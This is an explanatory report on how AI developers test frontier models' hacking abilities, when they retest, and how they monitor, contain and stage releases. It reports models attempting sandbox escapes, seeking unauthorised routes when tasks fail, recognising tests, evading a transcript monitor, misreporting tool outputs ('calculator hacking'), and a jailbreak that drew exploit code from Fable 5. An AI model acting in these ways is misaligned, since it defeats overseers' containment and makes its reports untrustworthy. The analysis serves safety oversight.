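OpenAI has removed the package store from the affected environment. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and bars that code from reaching the internet, even through another service. It has also expanded its use of monitors that read models' written reasoning and actions. Staff should be notified within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

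Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one barrier, the configuration of the environment. It has since added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run. Anthropic now asks outside testers to normally disconnect tests from the internet, verify this before each evaluation, and first have the model try to break out under close supervision. It also asks them to tell the model in the prompt what it must not do, since a statement such as "you do not have internet access" may turn out to be false.

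AISI is making similar changes after its July incident. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI is tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and redesigning tests so that containment doesn't depend on the model's behavior.

Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that every task has a solution, because models often look for unauthorised routes when the intended one fails. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. But removing every unsolved task would also remove the hardest valid ones, which testers need to find a model's limits. Testers could instead plant flaws they know how to exploit, although this may make the test less realistic.

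The evidence that the changes work comes mainly from applying them to past incidents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own cases. However, Anthropic's separate monitors, which examine transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

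These checks are encouraging, but the developers ran them on incidents they already understood. The checks also can't measure how people will respond to an alert, and OpenAI's staff had allowed testing to continue after the June alert. Anthropic searched recent transcripts from its internal sandboxes and found that models had used configuration errors, but it found no case in which a model broke through to outside systems it was not supposed to reach. Deliberate escape attempts provide more direct evidence, because testers know they told the model to try.

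## When a model has to be tested again

A hacking test measures what a model can do on the day of the test, but developers rely on the result for months. They can test again after a set period, after a change to the model, or when new evidence shows that the model can do more than the last test showed. Most rules combine these triggers because each one misses some cases where a new test is needed.

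### What each trigger misses

A fixed interval is the easiest rule to check, since anyone can see whether a developer has missed a date. It can also catch gains from causes nobody thought of, if testers use the best current scaffolds and budgets instead of repeating the old test exactly. But if a developer tests every six months, a powerful scaffold published a week after one test could go unexamined until the next.

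Testing after every change to the model would catch a jump like the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it would miss gains that come from changes outside the weights. A rule that required testing only when the product name changed would also have missed the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint. Full tests are slow, so developers also need to decide which changes are large enough to justify one. If each of 20 updates raised a model's ability by 10%, none might seem worth a full test, yet together they would multiply its ability by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Developers can reduce this problem by comparing each version with the last one they fully tested, instead of the one just before it.

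New evidence is the most direct reason to test a model again, and companies can act on it quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was then unreleased. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It was already looking for such evidence, but with a model in public use, the evidence might be a successful attack, which comes too late, or a new technique whose inventor has good reasons to keep it secret.

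### How long a safety margin lasts

The validity period is the time for which developers can rely on a capability test. A simple formula gives a rough idea of its length. Suppose that ability doubles every *d* months, and that the threshold lies at *m* times the level testers measured. After *t* months, ability has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). It reaches the threshold when that factor equals *m*, so the validity period is

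*V* = *d* × log₂(*m*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that fit into the margin. With *m* = 4, there is room for two.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. A fourfold margin would last 16 months at the older rate but 9.4 months at the newer one, so yearly tests would be frequent enough only at the older rate. A company that tested a model in November 2025 could have scheduled the next test for early 2027, then learned in February 2026 that it should test again by about the end of that summer.

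Other estimates also depend on the starting date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten professional security experts. Lyptus found that offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. For METR's software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

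| Estimate | Doubling time | Twofold margin lasts | Fourfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 9.8 months | 19.6 months |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | 11.4 months |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |
| METR's tasks, software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 4.2 months | 8.4 months |

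The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so a fourfold margin would last 8.2 to 10 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

A developer can also solve the formula for the margin that a given testing schedule requires. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, testing once a year is safe only if the threshold is at least 5.9 times the measured level. The threshold must be at least 2.4 times the measured level for testing every six months, and at least 1.6 times for testing every three months.

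Testing takes up part of the validity period. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious successes for cheating. If the result is bad, the developer needs more time to strengthen the safeguards.

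### Why the formula is only a rough guide

The margin *m* is harder to establish than the doubling time. The formula works only on a scale where "four times as capable" has a clear meaning, such as time horizons. Puzzle scores don't work because a model that solves 76% of the puzzles can't double its score. Companies also describe their thresholds in words, such as removing bottlenecks to hacking at scale, and it is unclear how many hours of expert work such a threshold corresponds to.

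Anthropic has tried to use a numerical margin. The first version of its safety policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", measured by how far a model could be scaled up. In a review of its first year under that policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

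The measured level is uncertain too. METR (2026) suggested that correcting errors in its estimates of how long tasks take people might lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 30% reduction would add about half a doubling to the margin, or 2.4 months at AISI's February rate. The same errors may make 80% horizons about 20% too low, and correcting this would shorten the validity period by about 1.2 months. These corrections apply to METR's tasks, but AISI's estimates have a similar weakness because experts guessed many of its task times.

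**All of these trends compare successive models, not one model over time.** AISI keeps the token limit and scaffold the same, so its trend mainly measures the effect of new weights. While a deployed model's weights stay fixed, its ability might grow much more slowly than the trend, or jump by the whole margin when somebody publishes a better scaffold. The formula assumes smooth growth, so it would not predict such a jump.

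The trends are a better guide to when a model's successor might cross a threshold. To estimate *d* for a model already in use, developers could keep its weights fixed and retest it every few months with the best scaffold and largest budget they can afford at the time. For a model that learns from its users, they would also have to test saved copies of the weights as they change.

### Tests that have reached their ceiling

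Testing more often helps only if the test can detect an improvement. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The reason lies in how METR calculates a horizon. It fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, which can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

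Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes a human *t* hours, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the suite has few tasks longer than *h*, METR has to guess where the curve would cross 50%.

For example, suppose *k* = 1 and a test contains 31 tasks of eight hours each. A model with a 40-hour horizon should solve about 26 of them, and a model with an 80-hour horizon about 28. The second model's horizon is twice as long, but a slightly different choice of tasks could produce the same difference in scores. METR's actual suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. It had only 14 such tasks before METR expanded it in January (METR, 2026).

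A doubling in ability that used up half of a fourfold margin could therefore go unnoticed even with monthly testing, because the score would be near-perfect each time. That score would still show that the model is at least as good as the hardest tasks require, but it could not support an inability argument for a higher threshold.

The remedy is to use harder tasks. AISI's hardened range distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from the Astra models, which the older corporate range might not have done. But the Astra models solved the hardened range so consistently that it can show little further improvement in success rates.

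### Retesting rules in company frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often test a model's hacking ability at three stages before release: before they add safety measures, after they add them, and as close to release as possible. Each company's framework determines whether anyone tests the model again after release.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had the most mechanical rule, a three-month interval between evaluations. Anthropic later disclosed that it had completed one round three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as choosing the best of several attempts. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

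From October 2024, the policy required Anthropic to carry out a full assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for those improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect. This was a sensible response to non-model gains, since an assessment could come due even if training compute did not increase.

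Anthropic dropped this rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models. The report must include evaluation results for each model, but the policy doesn't set a maximum age for them, so Anthropic could apparently rely on an old test.

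Anthropic must also publish an analysis outside this schedule when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. These rules refer to chemical and biological weapons, dangerous behaviour by the model itself, and automated research. They do not mention hacking. The current policy has no threshold for hacking either, although the Frontier Model Forum's summary of Anthropic's thresholds from January 2026 included one. Anthropic still tests for hacking and can include it in its reports.

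Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI assesses a model whenever a new or updated deployment might plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address, rather than at fixed intervals. Such deployments include new frontier models, much more capable agents, and major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

Smaller updates also count if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is somewhat circular, because OpenAI has to notice the increase before the rule requires a closer look. OpenAI normally assumes that fine-tuning a model rated below High will not require extra safeguards, unless it has reason to believe the model has become significantly more capable.

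OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". An outsider's better scaffold could therefore lead to a new test, but OpenAI decides when one is necessary.

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These measures could catch a dangerous ability sooner, but they do not set a date for retesting a released model.

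Google DeepMind's approach has been closest to the validity formula. In 2024, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* replaced these numbers with an "alert threshold", set low enough to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next tests. If progress sped up and *d* fell, Google DeepMind could adjust the schedule by testing more often, or the margin by lowering the threshold. Without published numbers, outsiders cannot check whether the adjustment is large enough.

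### When the law treats a changed model as new

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that continual learning would strain rules that treat a model as a finished product. Legislators often use training compute to decide which models to regulate, but he says compute would become a less reliable guide if models gained abilities afterwards. An audit before release would also become less useful, because it could not detect what a model learned later. If every user's copy developed differently, there could be at least as many models to regulate as users.

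The compute problem is most serious for small models. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. A model above that limit remains covered whatever it learns from its users, but a much smaller model could become good at hacking through use and stay far below the limit. The EU's AI Act is more flexible, because the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if its training compute is below the Act's limit of 10²⁵ operations.

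Wilf-Townsend's criticism fits SB 53 well. The law requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so the law largely leaves that decision to them. It also assumes that the developer releases the modified version at a particular time, which would be hard to identify if the weights changed with every conversation.

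The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to review their safety protocols every year, taking into account any changes in their models' capabilities. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

The argument is weaker against the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must update their risk assessment when they have reasonable grounds to believe the old justification no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more inference compute, so a company may have to reassess a model even if its weights have not changed. If the company makes a deliberate change, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model.

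The Code also requires signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. One of the exceptions is for models whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. A company would need recent evidence to know this, particularly if the model kept learning.

Developers now have to reconcile these rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the Code, but it still bases its own decisions on its Preparedness Framework.

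### Who is responsible for what a model learns

Wilf-Townsend also argues that continual learning would make it harder to decide who is liable for harm. Today, the companies that understand frontier models best also control what goes into them, so regulators have an obvious target. If models learned from their users, some of that control would pass to people who know much less about the models.

He gives the example of a developer that takes care to prevent its model from discriminating by race. Another company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent's everyday use then gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change unintentionally and had little ability to detect it. The developer had the expertise but did not control what the agent taught the model. The second company knew the industry and chose to adapt the model for it, so it might be responsible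 too.

The same difficulty would arise if a shared model learned to write better exploits from a security company's work and another customer used those exploits in an attack. Holding the attacker responsible seems reasonable, but attackers are hard to find and may be unable to pay. A court might then have to decide whether the developer should have let the model learn from that work.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Everyday learning by one customer would be very unlikely to reach that level. This threshold determines who must carry out duties such as documentation, but not who must pay for damage. California's SB 53 allows the state's attorney general to seek penalties from developers that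 break its rules, but it does not settle how developers, intermediaries and users should share liability for an attack.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from December 2026, addresses this more directly. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability simply because a defect appeared later, if software or an update under its control caused the defect. This would make it harder for a developer that hosts a learning model to blame its users for everything the model learned. The directive mainly protects individuals against injury, property damage and loss of data, so a company whose network was attacked would usually have to rely on other law.

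### Change plans agreed in advance

Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might respond to models that keep learning by examining individual copies, or by controlling how developers allow their models to change. Continuous monitoring of every copy could intrude on users' privacy. Medical-device regulators already have experience controlling such changes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without applying again if it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. A plan can cover automatic changes and changes that differ from one hospital to another. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues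 to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment.

A developer might let a language model's memory network learn from users while keeping the main weights fixed. It could save a copy every week, run a short set of hacking tests on it, and restore the previous copy if the score rose above an agreed limit. Every few months, it could run a full test and compare the result with that of the version originally approved, to catch small gains that had added up. This plan would combine all three triggers and set a definite point at which to stop the learning.

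The comparison with medical devices is imperfect, though. A program that looks for tumours in scans has a narrow purpose, and its manufacturer can check each version against scans with known diagnoses. Hacking involves many skills, and the strongest models have already reached the ceiling of some tests. A change plan would also cover only the developer's changes, not a scaffold that an attacker builds. And the FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models require a regulator to approve a model before release.

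## Watching for new abilities between tests

Between full tests, developers can look for signs that a model can do more than the last test showed. They can follow what outsiders publish about it, watch how customers use it, or examine the model itself. If a model's weights are fixed, they contain nothing new to find, so for today's products most of the evidence has to come from outside publications and customer use.

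### Public sources

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers follow leaderboards for AI agents, such as Cybench for hacking and SWE-Bench for programming, as well as GitHub, research archives, X and Reddit. When someone publishes a better scaffold, developers can rerun their own hacking tests with it. Following these sources takes little effort, and developers could start retesting within days of publication.

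A leaderboard score depends on both the model's weights and its scaffold, and the top entries often use the newest models. To find an improvement that comes from the scaffold, a developer should look for an old model whose score has suddenly risen.

Threat reports, in which companies describe attacks they have seen, can reveal a scaffold that its inventor kept private, but only after somebody has used it in an attack. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers also join platforms where companies share such information.

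Developers can predict some gains without waiting for a report. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting most promising for inference gains, which follow fairly regular curves. On AISI's example figures, an attacker with a fixed budget would succeed about five percentage points more often each time token prices halved. The effects of new scaffolds and restricted assets are harder to predict.

### From a reported technique to a new safeguard

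In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to a retest and a changed safeguard within three weeks. A developer would take much the same steps for a reported scaffold.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's account of what happened after it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a small group of trusted partners could use, but it has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

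The US government learned of the report and, on June 12, barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The technique had got past a safeguard, but its output was not evidence of a new ability.

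Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30.

Running weaker models on the same tasks is a good, inexpensive way to tell a new ability from a failed safeguard. But the comparison covers only the flaws in the report, so it can't rule out that the same technique would have worked on harder ones. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to find nothing alarming. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

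The company and the government disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a widely used model, and that the same standard would halt almost all new releases. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since begun to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It has four criteria:

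- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can obtain it.

The first criterion would help developers recognise a new ability, but its baseline is what freely available models can do. As those models improve, the same jailbreak would score lower, even though the attacks it makes possible would be just as harmful. A low score therefore means that blocking this one model would achieve little, even if the ability is dangerous.

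### What usage can reveal

When attackers use a model through its developer's service, every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can catch a private scaffold in use or a very long run that achieves something the testers never saw. Classifiers can react within seconds, but only after someone starts misusing the model.

The main difficulty is telling attackers from defenders. According to Anthropic, the Fable 5 jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, as a conscientious programmer would. Fable 5's classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*,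 reports that Anthropic sorts hacking-related prompts into those it allows, monitors or blocks.

The 99% figure applies only to one known technique, not to all attacks. Even a classifier that caught 99% of all attacks would raise many false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 sessions in a million are attacks and the classifier also flags 1% of harmless sessions. It would flag 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless sessions, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

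Developers can reduce false alarms by looking at whole accounts. Suppose a classifier flags half of an attacker's requests and 1% of an ordinary programmer's, and that reviewers look at any account with at least five flags in 20 requests. If the flags were independent, reviewers would see over 99% of attackers and fewer than one programmer in 700,000. But a security professional asks about exploits all day, so would collect flags about as fast as an attacker. Account patterns separate people who work on hacking from people who don't, but developers still need identity checks or human judgement to tell defenders from attackers.

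Unusual inference compute is another possible signal, since long runs help models find flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for such runs automatically, but they doubt that misuse will stand out, because a legitimate company scanning a large program might use just as much computing. They find the signals more promising in combination. If a classifier flags possible misuse and computing use jumps at the same time, the provider might inspect selected records, unless the activity fits the known work of a verified user.

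This monitoring reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this policy causes real problems with customers. Keeping data for less time would make it harder to spot an attack spread over several weeks. Cloud companies face a harder problem, because many customers rent computers to keep their work confidential. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

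### Checks on a model that keeps learning

If a model's weights change during use, its developer can also look for new abilities in the model itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several ways to do this, none of them fully developed.

A drift bound requires the model to stay within a set distance of the version that testers examined, and triggers a new evaluation if it moves too far. A computer can check this after every update at almost no cost. The difficult part is choosing a distance that means something. The simplest choice is the straight-line distance between the old weights *W*₀ and the new weights *W*:

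‖*W* − *W*₀‖ = √(Σ(*wᵢ* − *wᵢ*⁰)²)

In a model with 8 billion weights, changing every weight by 0.0001 gives a distance of about 8.9 between the old and new weights. Changing only a million of them by 0.009 gives roughly the same distance, but could affect the model's behaviour very differently. A developer could instead measure how much the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts have changed. This tracks behaviour more directly, but if only one prompt in 1,000 concerns exploits, a large improvement at exploits would barely affect the average.

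An update log records what the model learned and when. Once another check has found a new ability, the developer can use the log to trace where the ability came from and restore a copy of the model saved before that point. The log doesn't detect new abilities itself, and a detailed one could contain customers' private code and conversations.

The initiative also suggests separating the stable parts of the model, which hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. Titans has a similar split between fixed main weights and a memory network that changes. The separation might protect refusals, although the stable part still has to work with whatever the learning part outputs. It would not prevent gains in hacking ability, because the learning part exists to gain abilities.

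Researchers could also check whether the internal features that produce refusals survive each update. Examining 50 known features, for example, could replace trying thousands of prompts, and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods for finding features assume a model that stays the same, and the refusal direction that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked was a poor guide to whether a model still refused. Even a perfect check of refusal features would miss gains in hacking ability.

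### What a certified update guarantees

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, go further than a drift bound by proving how every model within certain limits will perform. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a property that the model must keep, such as a minimum accuracy on a task it has already learned.
2. Give each weight a range around its current value. Together, the ranges describe all the models that updates may produce.
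3. Pass these ranges through the network, instead of single numbers, to calculate the worst answer that any of those models could give to each test example.
4. Widen the ranges as far as possible while the worst case still meets the requirement.

The developer can then train the model on anything. If training pushes a weight outside its range, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted value. The guarantee holds even if an attacker chose the training data.

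For example, suppose an input of 3 is multiplied by a weight between 1.9 and 2.1. The output must lie between 5.7 and 6.3. If any output above 5 gives the right answer, every permitted model gets it right. But if the result is then multiplied by two more weights, each between 0.9 and 1.1, the final output could be from 4.6 to 7.6, and the proof fails because that range extends below 5.

The same difficulty is greater in real networks. The ranges grow with each layer, and the calculation also overestimates them. To keep the guarantee in a deep network, the method may have to make the ranges for the early layers so narrow that those layers can hardly learn.

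This limits how large a model the method is useful for. In one experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a whole network, but it had only three layers and recognised handwritten digits. In their language experiments, they used large language models to turn text into lists of numbers, left those models unchanged, and certified only a single added layer that classified hate speech or the mood of a text.

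The guarantee can also leave the model little room to learn. In one test on digits, a model restricted to its certified ranges reached 20% accuracy on a second task. It reached 73% when the researchers used sample data from that task to decide which weights to leave free. A developer whose model learns from users wouldn't know which sample data to use, because they wouldn't know in advance what users would teach it.

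Even if such a method worked on a frontier model, it would not limit hacking ability in its current form. It guarantees that accuracy on an old task stays above a minimum, but a safety team needs to know that success at hacking stays below a maximum. One could try to certify a maximum score on a set of hacking tasks instead. The proof would then have to cover an agent that takes thousands of steps and reacts to what its tools return, rather than a model that gives one answer to one input. It would also apply only to tasks like those in the set, and only with the scaffold and budget used in the calculation.

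Certifying refusals would be easier, because a refusal can be a single answer. But the guarantee assumes that future requests resemble a random sample of the test requests, and attackers deliberately choose requests that differ from those in the test.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also compare two versions of a model on the work people give it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. Researchers take conversations users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the rate of each kind serves as a forecast for the released model. After release, the researchers check real conversations the same way to see whether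 the forecast was right.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers improved their method after the model's release, but finalized these forecasts before looking at the real rates.

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
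| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Helping with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Misreporting what its tools returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating things it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real product's conditions closely enough.

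Across three releases, when the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Many rates hardly changed, which favoured that assumption.

This is evidence about behaviour, and none of the 20 categories measures how well a model can hack. Help with illegal hacking would probably count as non-violent wrongdoing, but a rise in that category could mean the model refused less often while its skills stayed the same. The sample also left out business accounts, programmers who connect to the model directly, and Codex, where much of the serious security work probably takes place.

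The method could reveal a new ability only if an old conversation called for it and somebody checked for it. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated search of the replies would have caught calculator hacking, then still unknown, before the release of GPT-5.1. But calculator hacking was fairly common. A sample of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including a dangerous event that occurred once in 10 million.

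A developer could adapt the method by replaying security tasks that the old model had failed and checking whether the new one succeeds. The new model's commands would need to be run for real, because another model's guess about whether an exploit worked is poor evidence that it did. Williams and colleagues have taken a step in this direction for Codex by running some of the new model's commands in a copy of the original code. When a separate model then tried to tell real work from simulated work, it chose the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

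### Learned tests, costs and downloaded weights

A learning model might come to recognise tests even if developers run them only on copies that they then discard. Tests that replay real conversations are harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it recognised at least 98.9% of ordinary tests. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of replayed ones. The developer would have to replay conversations that the model had not already learned from. Otherwise the model might repeat what it had learned.

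Continuous testing is also expensive, more because of the number of models and the people needed to check the results than because of computing. At $85 per attempt, ten attempts a week at AISI's corporate network would cost about $44,000 a year. That is little for a frontier developer with one model, but if 500 companies each had their own copy that kept learning, the same tests would cost about $22 million a year. Developers could save money by running cheap checks all the time and full tests only when a check gave a warning, but they would miss any gain that the cheap checks couldn't detect.

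Automation can help with some of the work. OpenAI's models already try to break out of its training environments, and the company is building systems to run such attacks continuously. Better protection can still delay other work. OpenAI kept many Astra training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to environments that met its new security standard.

The developer's usage monitoring doesn't cover weights that people download and run elsewhere. Cloud companies might notice misuse on computers they rent out, but inspecting confidential work there could require technical advances as well as legal permission. Anyone, including the developer, can still retest the published weights whenever a better scaffold appears. If the result is alarming, nobody can recall the copies already in circulation or add a classifier to them. But the result could help defenders decide which systems to repair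 first, and the developer decide whether to publish the weights of its next model.

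## Releasing in stages, with defenders first

Even good monitoring can miss a new ability, so developers can also limit damage by giving a model to a few users first and widening access in steps. This lets developers learn what the model can do before many people have it. It also gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar model.

To learn about a model, a developer needs many early users who will try unusual things with it. Suppose one user in 1,000 would invent a scaffold that makes the model much more dangerous. A trial with 50 users would have about a 5% chance of including such a person, and one with 3,000 would have about a 95% chance. To get software repaired, a few skilled teams may be enough if they maintain programs that millions of people use.

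The right time to widen access also depends on the goal. A developer that stages a release to learn about the model can widen access once new users stop finding anything surprising. Giving defenders a head start could take much longer, because access has to stay limited until system owners have installed the fixes.

A trial with trusted users can also miss weaknesses in the public safeguards. Anthropic's partners used Mythos 5 without Fable 5's stronger safeguards, so their work could not have revealed the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5.

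### Matching access to ability

Differential access is a strategy for favouring defenders by deciding who can use a model's hacking abilities, and when. As well as blocking misuse, the developer looks for defenders who would benefit and helps them start using the model. The approach becomes stricter as models become more capable.

| Approach | Which models it suits | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
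| Promote access | Those with modest abilities, or abilities that open-weight models already match | Everyone, with early access, funding or practical help for defenders |
| Manage access | Those that are useful to both sides and carry a substantial risk | Users who pass identity checks, with priority for those whose work protects others |
| Deny by default | Those that could give many attackers the abilities of a state | A few vetted defenders, perhaps only in a supervised environment |

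The right form of early access depends on the defenders as well as the model. A large security company may be able to safely use a model that writes exploits. A small hospital needs protection just as much, but may have nobody who can do so. A developer or government could keep control of the model, use it to run simulated attacks on the hospital's network, and report the weaknesses to the hospital.

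The right approach for a model also changes over time. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, restricting the original mainly hinders defenders.

Developers can vary the model as well as the access rules. With capability-tiered checkpoints, the public would get a version with limited hacking skills, and vetted users would get a more capable one. Anyone who bypassed the public version's refusals would then gain less.

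OpenAI's tiers provide only a little of this protection. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the restricted GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, the set of exploit-writing tasks involved in the Hugging Face incident, and the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. The tiers differ mainly in which requests the models refuse, so the public tier depends heavily on its refusals and classifiers.

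*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter separation, in which developers run offensive agents only inside audited cyber ranges and use the findings to build separate agents for defence. But much of the knowledge is useful for both attack and defence. An agent that can recognise a flaw to repair it could also point it out to an attacker.

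### Four staged releases in 2026

Developers used staged release for several of the year's most capable models.

| Model | First users | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Vetted users in Anthropic's Project Glasswing | In June, public release of Fable 5, a later model with strong safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, early summer | Organisations approved by the US government | General release in July |
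| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | A limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme | Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers, planned for the following days |
| GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November | Selected customers in Daybreak Red | All Daybreak Red customers, planned for the following weeks |

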